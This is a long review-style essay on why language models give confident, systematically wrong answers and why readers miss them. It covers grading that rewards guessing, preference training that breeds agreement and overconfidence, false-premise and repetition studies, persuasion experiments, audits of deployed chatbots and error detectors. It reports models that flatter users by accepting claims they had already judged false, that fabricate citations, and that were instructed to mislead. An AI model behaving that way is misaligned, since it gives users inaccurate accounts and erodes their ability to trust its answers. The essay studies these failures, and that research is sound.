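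Besides the missing controls, these studies differ in how much room there was to improve. Claude Opus 4.6 already met every condition in CORE-100, so no prompt could improve that part of its score, whereas Jo's baseline was zero. This difference does not explain the result for GPT-5.4, which had plenty of room to improve. All of its missed conditions required an object to be present, yet each of the three instructions raised its overall pA by only 0.4 points, or two or three points on those 16 scenarios. Li and colleagues did not test STAR itself, and their closest instruction, breaking down the goal, was the one that helped DeepSeek R1.

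Li, Krishnan and Padman report much worse side effects. On average across ten models, each of four instructions raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points when the condition applied, but widened the gap between accuracy with and without the condition by 44 to 47 points. Extended reasoning had a similar effect in four models, including DeepSeek R1, whose accuracy without the condition fell to 22% or less. With its usual reasoning, DeepSeek R1 was right in 88% of cases without the condition on the validated pairs, where a program read the choices. A grader given the original condition could produce a discrepancy this large, so the larger estimates of harm need to be confirmed with answers read by a program.

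STAR may well do more than make a model cautious, since the task step gives the model a specific reason to mention the car. A simple test would be to ask the same model, with the same instructions, whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card.

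## Why training rewards agreement and confident guesses

Associations, distractions and prominent details help determine which wrong answer a model gives, but they do not explain why it gives one at all when it could say "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining makes some errors unavoidable and that the usual way of grading models then rewards guessing.

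### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai and colleagues begin with an ideal case in which every statement in the training text is true. A model could avoid all errors by always replying "I don't know" or by reciting a random training text. But pretraining adjusts a model to match the probabilities of the text as a whole, and a model that did either would match them poorly.

To show that a model which does match them will make errors, the researchers compare writing with a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Half of the statements in this task are valid ones from the same source as the training text, and the other half are random picks from the set E of all plausible false statements. Any language model can act as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements, and otherwise rejects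 it. The share of false statements in the model's own writing then has a lower limit:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their share of the source text.

The limit follows from the two ways the judge can fail. If the judge accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes write it. If the judge rejects a valid statement, the model gives that statement too little probability. Unless the model overrates the statements the judge accepts, the missing probability goes to other rejected statements, most of which are false. The factor of 2 arises because valid and false statements each make up half of the task.

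The gap δ is a limited measure of calibration. Pretraining tends to make it small, because whenever δ isn't zero, scaling the probabilities of the accepted statements up or down would improve the model's predictions.

Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text. The judge can't distinguish the true date from the 364 false ones, so it is wrong half the time. If δ is zero, the limit is 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also the error rate from picking one of 365 dates at random.

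Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how often such unknown facts come up. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears there only once, about 20% of further statements from the same source will be about people whose birthday never appears there. The model may well have learned the birthdays that appear once, but counting them helps estimate how many others are missing. A well-calibrated model straight out of pretraining should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Corrections in the exact theorem lower this minimum to about 18% for 100 million training examples.

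Chatbots also give wrong answers for reasons other than missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts, although there is only one. The model processes the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spells the word out and counts correctly. Training text also contains false statements, which a model can learn like any others.

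### How grading favors guesses

Later training could teach a model to abstain when it does not know the answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose a model is 60% confident in an answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns nothing. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the same guess earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining is better. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) points makes answering worthwhile only when confidence exceeds t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

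| Confidence | No penalty | Penalty 1 (threshold 50%) | Penalty 3 (threshold 75%) | Penalty 9 (threshold 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and the penalty in the prompts of the mainstream benchmarks that developers already compete on. They expect additional hallucination tests to help little as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing.

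OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24% of the questions, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. Right-or-wrong grading puts o4-mini two percentage points ahead, despite its many more wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, o4-mini averages −2.01 points per question and the newer model −0.56. Both then do worse than a model that always abstains, which would score 0.

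The argument depends on developers selecting and training models to do well on such tests, because a test score does not itself change a model, as OpenAI acknowledges. But the incentive is direct in one common training method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. A program checks each answer and typically gives 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) points out that under this reward, a guess never scores worse than abstaining.

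### Why the errors point the same way

The argument explains why a model makes errors and why it guesses, but not why many of its wrong answers are wrong in the same direction. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong. A model that gave the same wrong date every time would also satisfy the inequality, because it bounds only the total probability of false statements, not how that probability is divided among them.

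Errors lean in a particular direction only when something, such as a better-known name, a word in the prompt or a short distance, favors one wrong answer over the others. Two of the causes that Kalai and colleagues list can do this: false statements in the training text and weaknesses in how a model represents a task. Their arguments about rare facts and grading can't explain why errors lean one way.

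This also limits the effect of a penalty, because a penalty discourages only low-confidence answers. Some of the models that Li and colleagues tested favored walking to the car wash by odds of many thousands to 1. If a model uses such odds to decide whether to abstain, no realistic penalty would make it abstain. Training a model to refuse questions it is uncertain about has the same limitation when a spurious correlation has made the model confident.

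*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader argument that hallucination is inevitable for every model. Its main proof numbers all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the correct answer to each question as something other than the answer given by the model with the same number, so every model gets at least one question wrong. The paper adds that no general method can answer some questions, such as whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop running.

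Kalai and colleagues hold that errors are inevitable only for models straight out of pretraining. As a counterexample to the claim that all models must make them, they describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise says "I don't know". This is compatible with Mohsin and colleagues' proof that no model can answer everything correctly. Mohsin and colleagues count any output other than the correct answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know", so their proof doesn't show that a model has to invent an answer.

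### Whether models follow a stated scoring rule

The more practical objection is that telling a model about a penalty may not change its behavior. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer and that they could abstain. The questions came from school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time, and these rates changed little as the penalty rose. At the highest penalty, a model that is right 90% of the time and wrong 10% averages 0.9 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1 points per question, whereas always abstaining would score zero.

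Kalai and colleagues later tested their proposal on four leading models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that these models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four still scored below a model that always abstains.

Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", this rose to 91%. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90%, which should have increased abstention, lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. The models were responding to the wording rather than the threshold, which the rise from 20% to 91% alone would not have shown.

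In another test, Moon gave the model the probability that its answer was correct, so the model only had to compare it with the threshold. The average score was 0.037, where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Two larger models did better, with Qwen3-14B scoring 0.46 and Microsoft's Phi-4 scoring 0.31, but raising the threshold still had little effect on how often they declined to answer ordinary questions.

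A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon had each model estimate how likely its answer was to be correct, adjusted the estimates using questions with known answers, and kept only the answers whose adjusted estimates exceeded the threshold. The models answered 46% of the questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. The adjustment did not always carry over to new material. When Moon fitted it on one set of questions and used it on another, the result at the 75% threshold was worse than always abstaining.

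Mohamadi and colleagues had more success when they built the penalty into training. They gave 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducted a penalty for a wrong answer. They first trained a small Qwen model on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, it got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model abstained on 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easier ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

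The drawback was clearer with a larger Qwen model on competition mathematics. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but right answers also fell, from about 89% to 63%, because the model abstained on a third of the problems. It gave up about three right answers for every wrong one it avoided, which is worthwhile if an error loses 10 points but not if it loses none.

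Each penalty required a separate model because a single model given the penalty in its prompt responded to it only weakly. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) claims the first success in training one model to follow different stated thresholds. It explains earlier failures by arguing that the size of the reward gave models little indication of which threshold applied. The new method controls how the thresholds vary during training so the model learns to tell them apart. If other researchers can reproduce this result, the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose could work as a training goal as well as a way to score tests.

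### How preference training favors agreement

Many requests have no answer that a program can check, so developers have people compare two replies and choose the better one. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the chatbot so that its replies get high scores. The reward model usually gives each reply a score r such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

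Suppose two replies are equally good except that A agrees with the user and B does not, and people choose A 55% of the time. A's score is higher than B's by the natural logarithm of 0.55/0.45, or about 0.2. Developers usually also penalize the chatbot for moving too far from its earlier behavior, with a strength β. The best balance between the score and the penalty multiplies the original odds of A over B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If β is 0.1, this factor is e², or about 7, and a chatbot that originally agreed half the time now agrees 88% of the time.

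A slight preference among raters can therefore become a strong habit. The same calculation applies if raters slightly prefer confident wording to hedged wording, as readers often do when they can't check the content. The figures are invented, and real training does not reach this ideal result exactly. Raters also mark down errors they notice, so the effect should be largest where errors are hard to spot. Preference training does reduce some other errors, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it makes models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

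### What preference training does to calibration

Kalai and colleagues reproduce a 2023 OpenAI figure showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. Moon provides newer evidence from four families of open models whose developers released a version from each stage of training. Moon measured overconfidence as the average probability a model gave its chosen option minus the share of correct answers. Between instruction tuning and preference training, overconfidence rose in all four families, by an average of 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy fell by only 0.5 points.

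The change resembles lowering the temperature. If a model assigns two options probabilities of 70% and 30%, and training doubles the difference between their logits, they become about 84% and 16%. If the model is still right in 70% of such cases, its confidence is now 14 points too high. Moon found that rescaling the logits with a suitable temperature removed almost all of the difference in calibration between the two stages. The models' ability to rank right answers above wrong ones by confidence was also nearly the same at both stages.

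Developers can therefore correct much of this overconfidence after training. Rescaling never changes which answer leads, however, so systematic errors remain.

Moon's result concerns the probabilities of answer options, not how confident the models' wording is. It also does not isolate the influence of human raters, because developers often have another language model choose the better reply.

### False premises and repeated claims

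A model can know that a claim is false and still go along with it when a user takes it for granted. Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology had models write true and false statements about a movie or book, then judge those statements in a separate conversation. The researchers then brought up a false statement as if it were true, for example by saying that they loved a scene that does not exist. They report in Stuff (2026) that models often accepted statements they had previously identified as false. The five models were versions of Grok, ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini (Evans, 2026, *RIT researchers find that AI chatbots have a truth problem*). Missing knowledge can't explain these cases, just as it couldn't explain why models carried out impossible tasks after noticing the problem.

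Arguments can also move a model away from a right answer. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chen and Lee, 2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy was only 27.32% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam with ten options per question, when a user kept arguing for wrong answers. The paper also found more sycophancy in newer open models than in older ones. Its test includes users who correct a model's mistakes. This control matters because a model that never changed its answer would resist every false claim but also ignore every valid correction.

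Repeating a false statement, even without arguing for it, can lead a model to accept it. Rodriguez, Hansen and colleagues at the University of Arizona studied this in *Fallibility, Persuadability, and Correctability of Large Language Models* (Scientific Reports, 2026). They wrote 100 false statements, such as "a square has five sides", and repeated them to seven models, in some cases up to 50 times. The models affirmed the false statements at rates from about 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 12.3% for GPT-3.5, according to Financial Express. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the 100 statements at first but accepted 18 after 50 repetitions. In 34 of 100 conversations, it switched back and forth between rejecting and accepting the same statement.

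All seven models were more susceptible on obscure topics, according to University of Arizona News. Four of them, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, corrected all their errors when the researchers showed them the replies again in a new conversation. This suggests that the earlier conversation caused the errors, although a request to review a reply may itself hint that something is wrong with it. DeepSeek-R1 appeared the easiest to persuade with arguments, but mostly because the researchers could not reliably interpret its sarcastic answers.

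The researchers link these errors to sycophancy. Contextual entrainment could produce the same result, because each repetition puts the false words into the prompt again. Repeating the statement in a quoted document that the user does not endorse could help separate the two explanations. The study is also a poor guide to current chatbots, because its models date from 2022 to early 2025 and even among them the rates differed by a factor of about 150.

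### How often leading models answer wrongly

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more recent benchmark that counts wrong answers and abstentions separately. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so an abstention counts as zero. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. In the original November 2025 results, only three models had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 4.8.

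In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released a new version of the benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, while Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers. The table below compares them, with approximate figures calculated from the published scores.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | just under 5% | about 22% |
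| Abstained or only partly right | about 37% | about 10% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |

Under right-or-wrong grading, Claude Fable 5.1 would score nine points higher than Gemini 4 Carbon, although it gives more than four times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of 3 points per error, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 about 2. Which model is better for a user depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

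Both models are more accurate than the leaders of a year earlier, and the new version of the benchmark is harder because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Abstention has improved less evenly. Artificial Analysis reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the older set of questions correctly and had a net score of 20. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 37% of all the questions, or 86% of those it did not answer correctly.

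Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate in the October results, at 4%. Its net score was not among the top three, which implies it answered fewer than half the questions correctly. A low rate can come from abstaining at the right times or from abstaining too often, and a model that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero.

The models presumably answered from memory, since the benchmark measures factual recall, but Artificial Analysis does not say on its results page whether they could search the web. A chatbot that looks up its answers may do better on such questions. But as Kalai and colleagues note, right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing.

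## Why readers miss fluent errors

A wrong answer does less harm if the reader notices it. But readers usually see only the chatbot's finished text, not the token probabilities or the other answers it was likely to give. They tend to judge the text by how fluent, detailed and confident it is, and by whether it fits what they expect. A systematic error can meet all four criteria, so readers can miss it.

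### Why the usual cues fail

An assured tone is some evidence that a person is right, because people who know little about a subject tend to write about it vaguely or hesitantly. Suppose people sound assured in 90% of their right answers but only 30% of their wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, an assured tone then triples the odds that an answer is right, so a reader who started at 50% confidence should move to 75%. If a chatbot sounds assured in 95% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones, its tone should not change the reader's confidence. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys the strategies people use with more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge.

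Chatbots write fluently about almost everything because they are trained largely to predict fluent text, and preference training can also make them sound confident. Asking the same question again may expose a random error but not a systematic one.

The details around a fluent error are often true. When a chatbot recommends walking to the car wash, it may add that 50 meters takes less than a minute on foot and that a short drive wastes fuel. Both claims are correct, so a reader who checks them may trust the conclusion more. The error may also match the reader's first thought. In Wunderlich's survey, 28.5% of people chose "walk", so the chatbot's reply would have confirmed their mistake.

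Readers don't share all the models' biases, however. People did far better than the models on the altered riddles, where the question contained everything needed for the right answer. A reader can catch that kind of error by rereading the question. But rereading doesn't help when a chatbot names a large city as the birthplace of a basketball player born in a small town, and someone who already knew the birthplace would have had little reason to ask.

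### Fluency and a conversational tone

Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands screened participants with a quiz and used four versions of chatbot conversations about *The Lord of the Rings*, combining high or low fluency with errors or no errors. According to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information just as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

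Participants probably noticed at least some of the errors but gave the chatbot enough credit for fluency to offset them. Suppose fluency adds f points to a rating and errors subtract e points. Since the fluent, wrong chatbot and the curt, correct one got equal ratings, f equals e. If nobody had noticed the errors, e would be zero, and the fluent chatbot should have been rated higher unless fluency didn't matter either. Readers who know less about a subject would probably penalize errors less, and so rate the fluent, wrong chatbot above the correct one.

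A friendly tone can have a similar effect even when the claim is absurd. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who believed they were testing a new health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt from a prepared list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants found the information more credible when the chatbot was highly conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weakening of what they call the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgment.

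All the participants received false information, so the experiment can't show whether a conversational tone also makes true answers more credible. If the tone raises belief in true and false answers equally, people become more trusting but no worse at telling them apart.

### The gap between the model's confidence and the reader's

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) separately measures two gaps between a model and its readers. The calibration gap is the difference in how well their confidence matches the model's accuracy. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well each can tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot is right 60% of the time and its average confidence is also 60%. If readers' confidence averages 82% for its right answers and 78% for its wrong ones, they are too trusting overall and barely distinguish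 between the two.

The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam, and gave GPT-4o short trivia questions. They calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities, then had the model write an explanation of its answer. Participants saw the question and the explanation, but not the model's confidence, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. In the researchers' illustrative example, the model's confidence is 46% and the reader's is 95%.

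In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may partly explain this. The researchers spread the questions across levels of model confidence, so the models answered only 50 to 63% of them correctly. Someone used to a chatbot's performance on easier questions might reasonably have expected more.

That objection doesn't apply to the second experiment, in which 179 people read explanations with three levels of expressed confidence and three lengths. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate.

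The wording of uncertainty was more useful. Both gaps narrowed when the analysis included only explanations whose wording matched the model's own confidence, cautious for low-confidence answers and assured for high-confidence ones. Readers can evidently use information about a model's confidence if the text contains it.

But matching a model's wording to its confidence, like penalizing wrong answers, helps only with errors the model makes at low confidence. If Qwen3-32B's wording matched its strong preference for walking to the car wash, its reply would open with something like "I am certain that you should walk". A reader who had learned to trust such statements would be more likely to follow this wrong advice.

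### How people use hedges and assurances

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examines how people respond when an AI system expresses confidence or doubt. Participants received answers from a system called Marvin and decided whether to rely on each one or look it up. When Marvin expressed confidence, nearly 90% of users relied on the answer, and when it expressed doubt, about 90% looked it up. Users also took plain statements, with no expression of confidence or doubt, as a sign that the system was certain. A chatbot that never mentions its confidence will therefore seem sure of everything.

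When the system's wording was a reliable guide to its accuracy, participants quickly learned to follow it. After 20 rounds, they relied on confident answers 99% of the time and on hedged ones about 1% of the time. In another condition, only 66% of the system's confident answers were right, but participants relied on 81% of them in the first 20 rounds. If they couldn't tell which were wrong, they would have accepted about 28 of the 34 wrong answers in every 100 confident ones. The overconfident answers still hurt their results after several rounds in which the wording was accurate again.

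The researchers made the wrong answers consistent by replacing a country's capital with the country's largest other city, such as Istanbul for Turkey. A model that favors well-known names could easily make the same error, so the experiment is a fairly good stand-in for systematic factual errors.

Hedging doesn't always reduce trust. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites one study in which a medium level of expressed uncertainty increased trust, and others in which explanations and human-like behavior increased reliance. Perhaps a moderate hedge makes a chatbot seem honest. If so, a developer could gain trust by adding mild hedges to all replies, which wouldn't help readers tell which ones are wrong.

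### Detail and persuasive argument

Adding detail makes an answer more convincing but also gives it more chances to be wrong. If each claim in an answer has a 97% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with three claims has a 91% chance of being entirely correct. That chance falls to 74% with ten claims and 40% with thirty.

Experiments on political persuasion found a similar pattern. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the wordiest chatbots produced the most misinformation. David Rand, one of the researchers, suggests that a chatbot that has to supply many facts eventually runs out of good ones and adds weaker ones. He thinks this explains why the most persuasive chatbots were also less accurate, rather than lies being more compelling in themselves.

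Readers who are undecided about a claim may not be able to tell from a conversation whether the chatbot is arguing for the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It moved average belief substantially in both directions, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the model as more informative and collaborative when it argued for the conspiracy, and afterwards they trusted AI more.

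Accuracy did have some advantages. Arguments against the theories produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections undid the effect of the false arguments. Truthful conversations also considerably improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while misleading ones had little effect on them.

Because the models were instructed to mislead, these results are evidence about readers, not about how often chatbots mislead people by mistake. The most effective remedy was telling the model to give only accurate information. This made it much less persuasive when arguing for conspiracies, presumably because it could identify many of the false claims as false. The remedy has limited relevance to systematic errors, because a model that confidently names the wrong birthplace can't identify the error and will present it as accurate information.

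### Summaries that change the message

A summary can mislead without an obviously false statement, and a person who reads it instead of the original has nothing to compare it with. Alessa, McAuley and colleagues at the University of California San Diego tested how often this happens and whether it affects purchases. The university's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that language models' summaries changed the sentiment of product reviews in 26.5% of cases. The summaries also left out nuances from later in the text, which may be another case of position affecting what a model uses.

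The researchers then had 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or summaries of those reviews. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The university describes customers as "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms.

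The researchers chose examples in which the summary had changed the message drastically, for instance from negative to positive, so the 32 points are not the average effect of a summary. If the effect were 32 points for all of the 26.5% of summaries that changed the sentiment and zero for the rest, the average would be about 8.5 points. Even this is probably too high for these reviews, because most changes of sentiment would be milder than the selected ones, and some presumably made a review more negative. Participants also only said what they would do and did not spend any money.

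The models were mostly small and are now old: Phi-3-mini, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-3-27B and GPT-3.5-turbo. Newer models may well summarize more faithfully, but the effect on readers depends less on the model, since a person who sees only a positive summary of a negative review would be misled whichever model wrote it. The researchers also tried 18 ways of reducing such changes and other errors. Some worked for particular models and tasks, but none always worked, and several made the models less reliable in other ways.

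### From doubting an answer to checking it

*Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates three things that earlier researchers often confuse. Skepticism is recognizing that an answer is wrong or may need checking, verification is consulting other sources, and reliance is using the answer in a decision. A user may doubt an answer and still follow it because checking seems too much trouble.

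This can be a sensible choice given what the user believes. If p is the probability that the answer is right, L is the loss from following a wrong answer and C is the cost of a check that always finds the error, checking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × L > C

Suppose a wrong answer would waste an hour and a check takes five minutes. A user who believes the chatbot is right 95% of the time expects to lose three minutes by not checking, so they skip the check. If the chatbot is actually right 66% of the time, the expected loss is about 20 minutes. The user's mistake is overestimating the chatbot's accuracy, and fluency, length and an assured tone tend to raise that estimate. Even an accurate overall estimate can be far too high for the kind of question on which a chatbot makes systematic errors.

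Liao and Sundar also tested ways to encourage checking. One group of participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A second group could click a button to check the information, a third had to do so before proceeding, and a fourth had neither the icon nor the button. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among participants who clicked a button. Nearly half of the participants checked the information when checking was available.

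People who click an optional button may be more skeptical to begin with, so their lower trust is weak evidence that checking changed their minds. The required button is a better test because everyone has to click it. A warning icon looks the same next to right and wrong answers, as do the general disclaimers under many chatbots, so a user who took it seriously would have to check everything.

### What audits find in deployed chatbots

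Laboratory experiments often use errors that the researchers wrote themselves, whereas audits have people assess answers from chatbots that the public uses. In one audit, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The staff scored the answers on five criteria, including whether they were factual, up to date and consistent from day to day.

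Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions. The recurring problems were harder to notice. Chatbots presented outdated figures or policies as current, and several gave a single rule for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ among its four nations. Such an answer is fluent, specific and correct for many readers, so a reader in Scotland may have no reason to suspect that it gives the rule for England. The report also found a few clear inconsistencies, which a user might notice by asking the same question twice.

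In a separate analysis in August, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims that were circulating online. Multiple models responded with misinformation, both before and after the charity published articles about the claims, so a lack of published corrections can't explain all of the errors. No chatbot repeated the central falsehood on the benchmark's more sensitive questions, which suggests that an audit's result depends heavily on the choice of questions.

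In an audit published in *BMJ Open*, researchers put 50 health questions to each of five chatbots, in versions from early 2025, and judged 49.6% of the 250 answers somewhat or highly problematic. LBC's *AI chatbots often 'hallucinate' and give inaccurate medical information, study says* gives figures of 58% for Grok, 52% for ChatGPT and 50% for Meta AI. With 50 questions each, that is 29, 26 and 25 answers, so the ranking depends on differences of only one to three answers. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. Their citations were often incomplete or fabricated, which matters because a list of references makes an answer look more trustworthy.

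The audit does not show that half of all health answers from chatbots are false. "Problematic" also covers incomplete answers, developers have since released newer models, and some questions were adversarial, meaning the researchers worded them to invite a bad answer. One was about which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy, which falsely implies that some are. Suppose a chatbot gives problematic answers to 70% of such questions and 30% of neutral ones. An audit with equal numbers of both would find 50% of answers problematic, but a user who asks one leading question in ten would get problematic answers 34% of the time.

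### Why an error rate does not identify a cause

An audit records how often answers to a fixed set of questions are wrong. To find out why, researchers have to change one part of a question and see whether the error changes too.

A user in Scotland asks a chatbot whether there is a charge for prescriptions, and it says that there is. Prescriptions are free in Scotland, but many patients in England pay. The chatbot may have failed to consider where the user lives, which the question didn't state. It may have learned the Scottish rule but given the English one because that is discussed more often. Or it may never have learned the Scottish rule. All three causes produce the same wrong answer, so an audit would count them as the same error.

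Further questions could help separate these causes. If the chatbot answers correctly once the user mentions living in Scotland, it had learned the rule but hadn't taken location into account. If it still describes the English rule, the researchers could ask it to list the rules for all four nations. A correct list would suggest that it has learned the Scottish rule but the English one overrides it when the question is asked normally. A wrong list would make it more likely that the chatbot hasn't learned the Scottish rule. A single test is not conclusive, because asking for a list also implies that the rules differ.

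The *BMJ Open* researchers attribute errors to biased or incomplete training data and to sycophancy. Both are plausible, but rating answers to fixed questions cannot distinguish between them. The researchers could have compared the original chemotherapy question with a neutral version that asks whether any alternative therapy is better, which keeps nearly all the same words and removes only the false assumption. If the bad answers disappeared, the chatbot's tendency to accept the assumption would be a more likely cause than the wording or false claims in its training data.

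Full Fact's daily repetition shows whether an error persists, which a single round of questions cannot. An error that appears on all 70 days is probably systematic, whereas one that comes and goes may be due to sampling. But an answer can also change from one day to the next because the developer updated the model or a search returned different pages, and the chatbot's user would not see any of this in the reply.

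## Detecting errors from the model's own uncertainty

A program can score how likely each reply is to be wrong by using information that readers don't see, such as token probabilities and repeated answers to the same question. Most such detectors assume that a model shows signs of uncertainty when it is wrong, and they do not check the answer against any outside source.

### Measuring a detector with AUROC

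Researchers usually rate these detectors by AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher score than a random correct one:

AUROC = P(score of a wrong answer > score of a correct answer)

Suppose a detector gives two wrong answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a correct one. The wrong answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A tie counts as half a pair. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank correct answers as more suspicious than wrong ones.

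AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Using a detector also requires choosing a threshold above which it raises an alarm, and if errors are rare, most of the alarms can be false even when the AUROC is high.

### Token probabilities

The cheapest detectors use the probabilities that the model computed while writing its reply. A common measure is perplexity, where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token:

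perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

If every token has a probability of 90%, perplexity is 1.11. If one token in four has a probability of only 20% and the rest have 90%, perplexity is 1.62. The detector treats higher perplexity as a sign of error. It adds almost no computation but needs token probabilities, which some providers withhold.

Averaging over tokens matters because the probability of a whole reply shrinks with its length. Ten tokens at 90% each have a joint probability of 35%, and twenty have 12%. But averaging can also hide an error. In a long sentence with one wrong year, the many predictable words around the year can keep perplexity low.

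In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) report that perplexity had an AUROC of 0.81 on short trivia answers from Llama-3.3-70B but only 0.71 on long factual replies. A more basic problem is that token probabilities combine doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording. A model that is sure of the answer may still have many ways to phrase it, so each phrasing has a low probability.

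### Asking the model whether its answer is true

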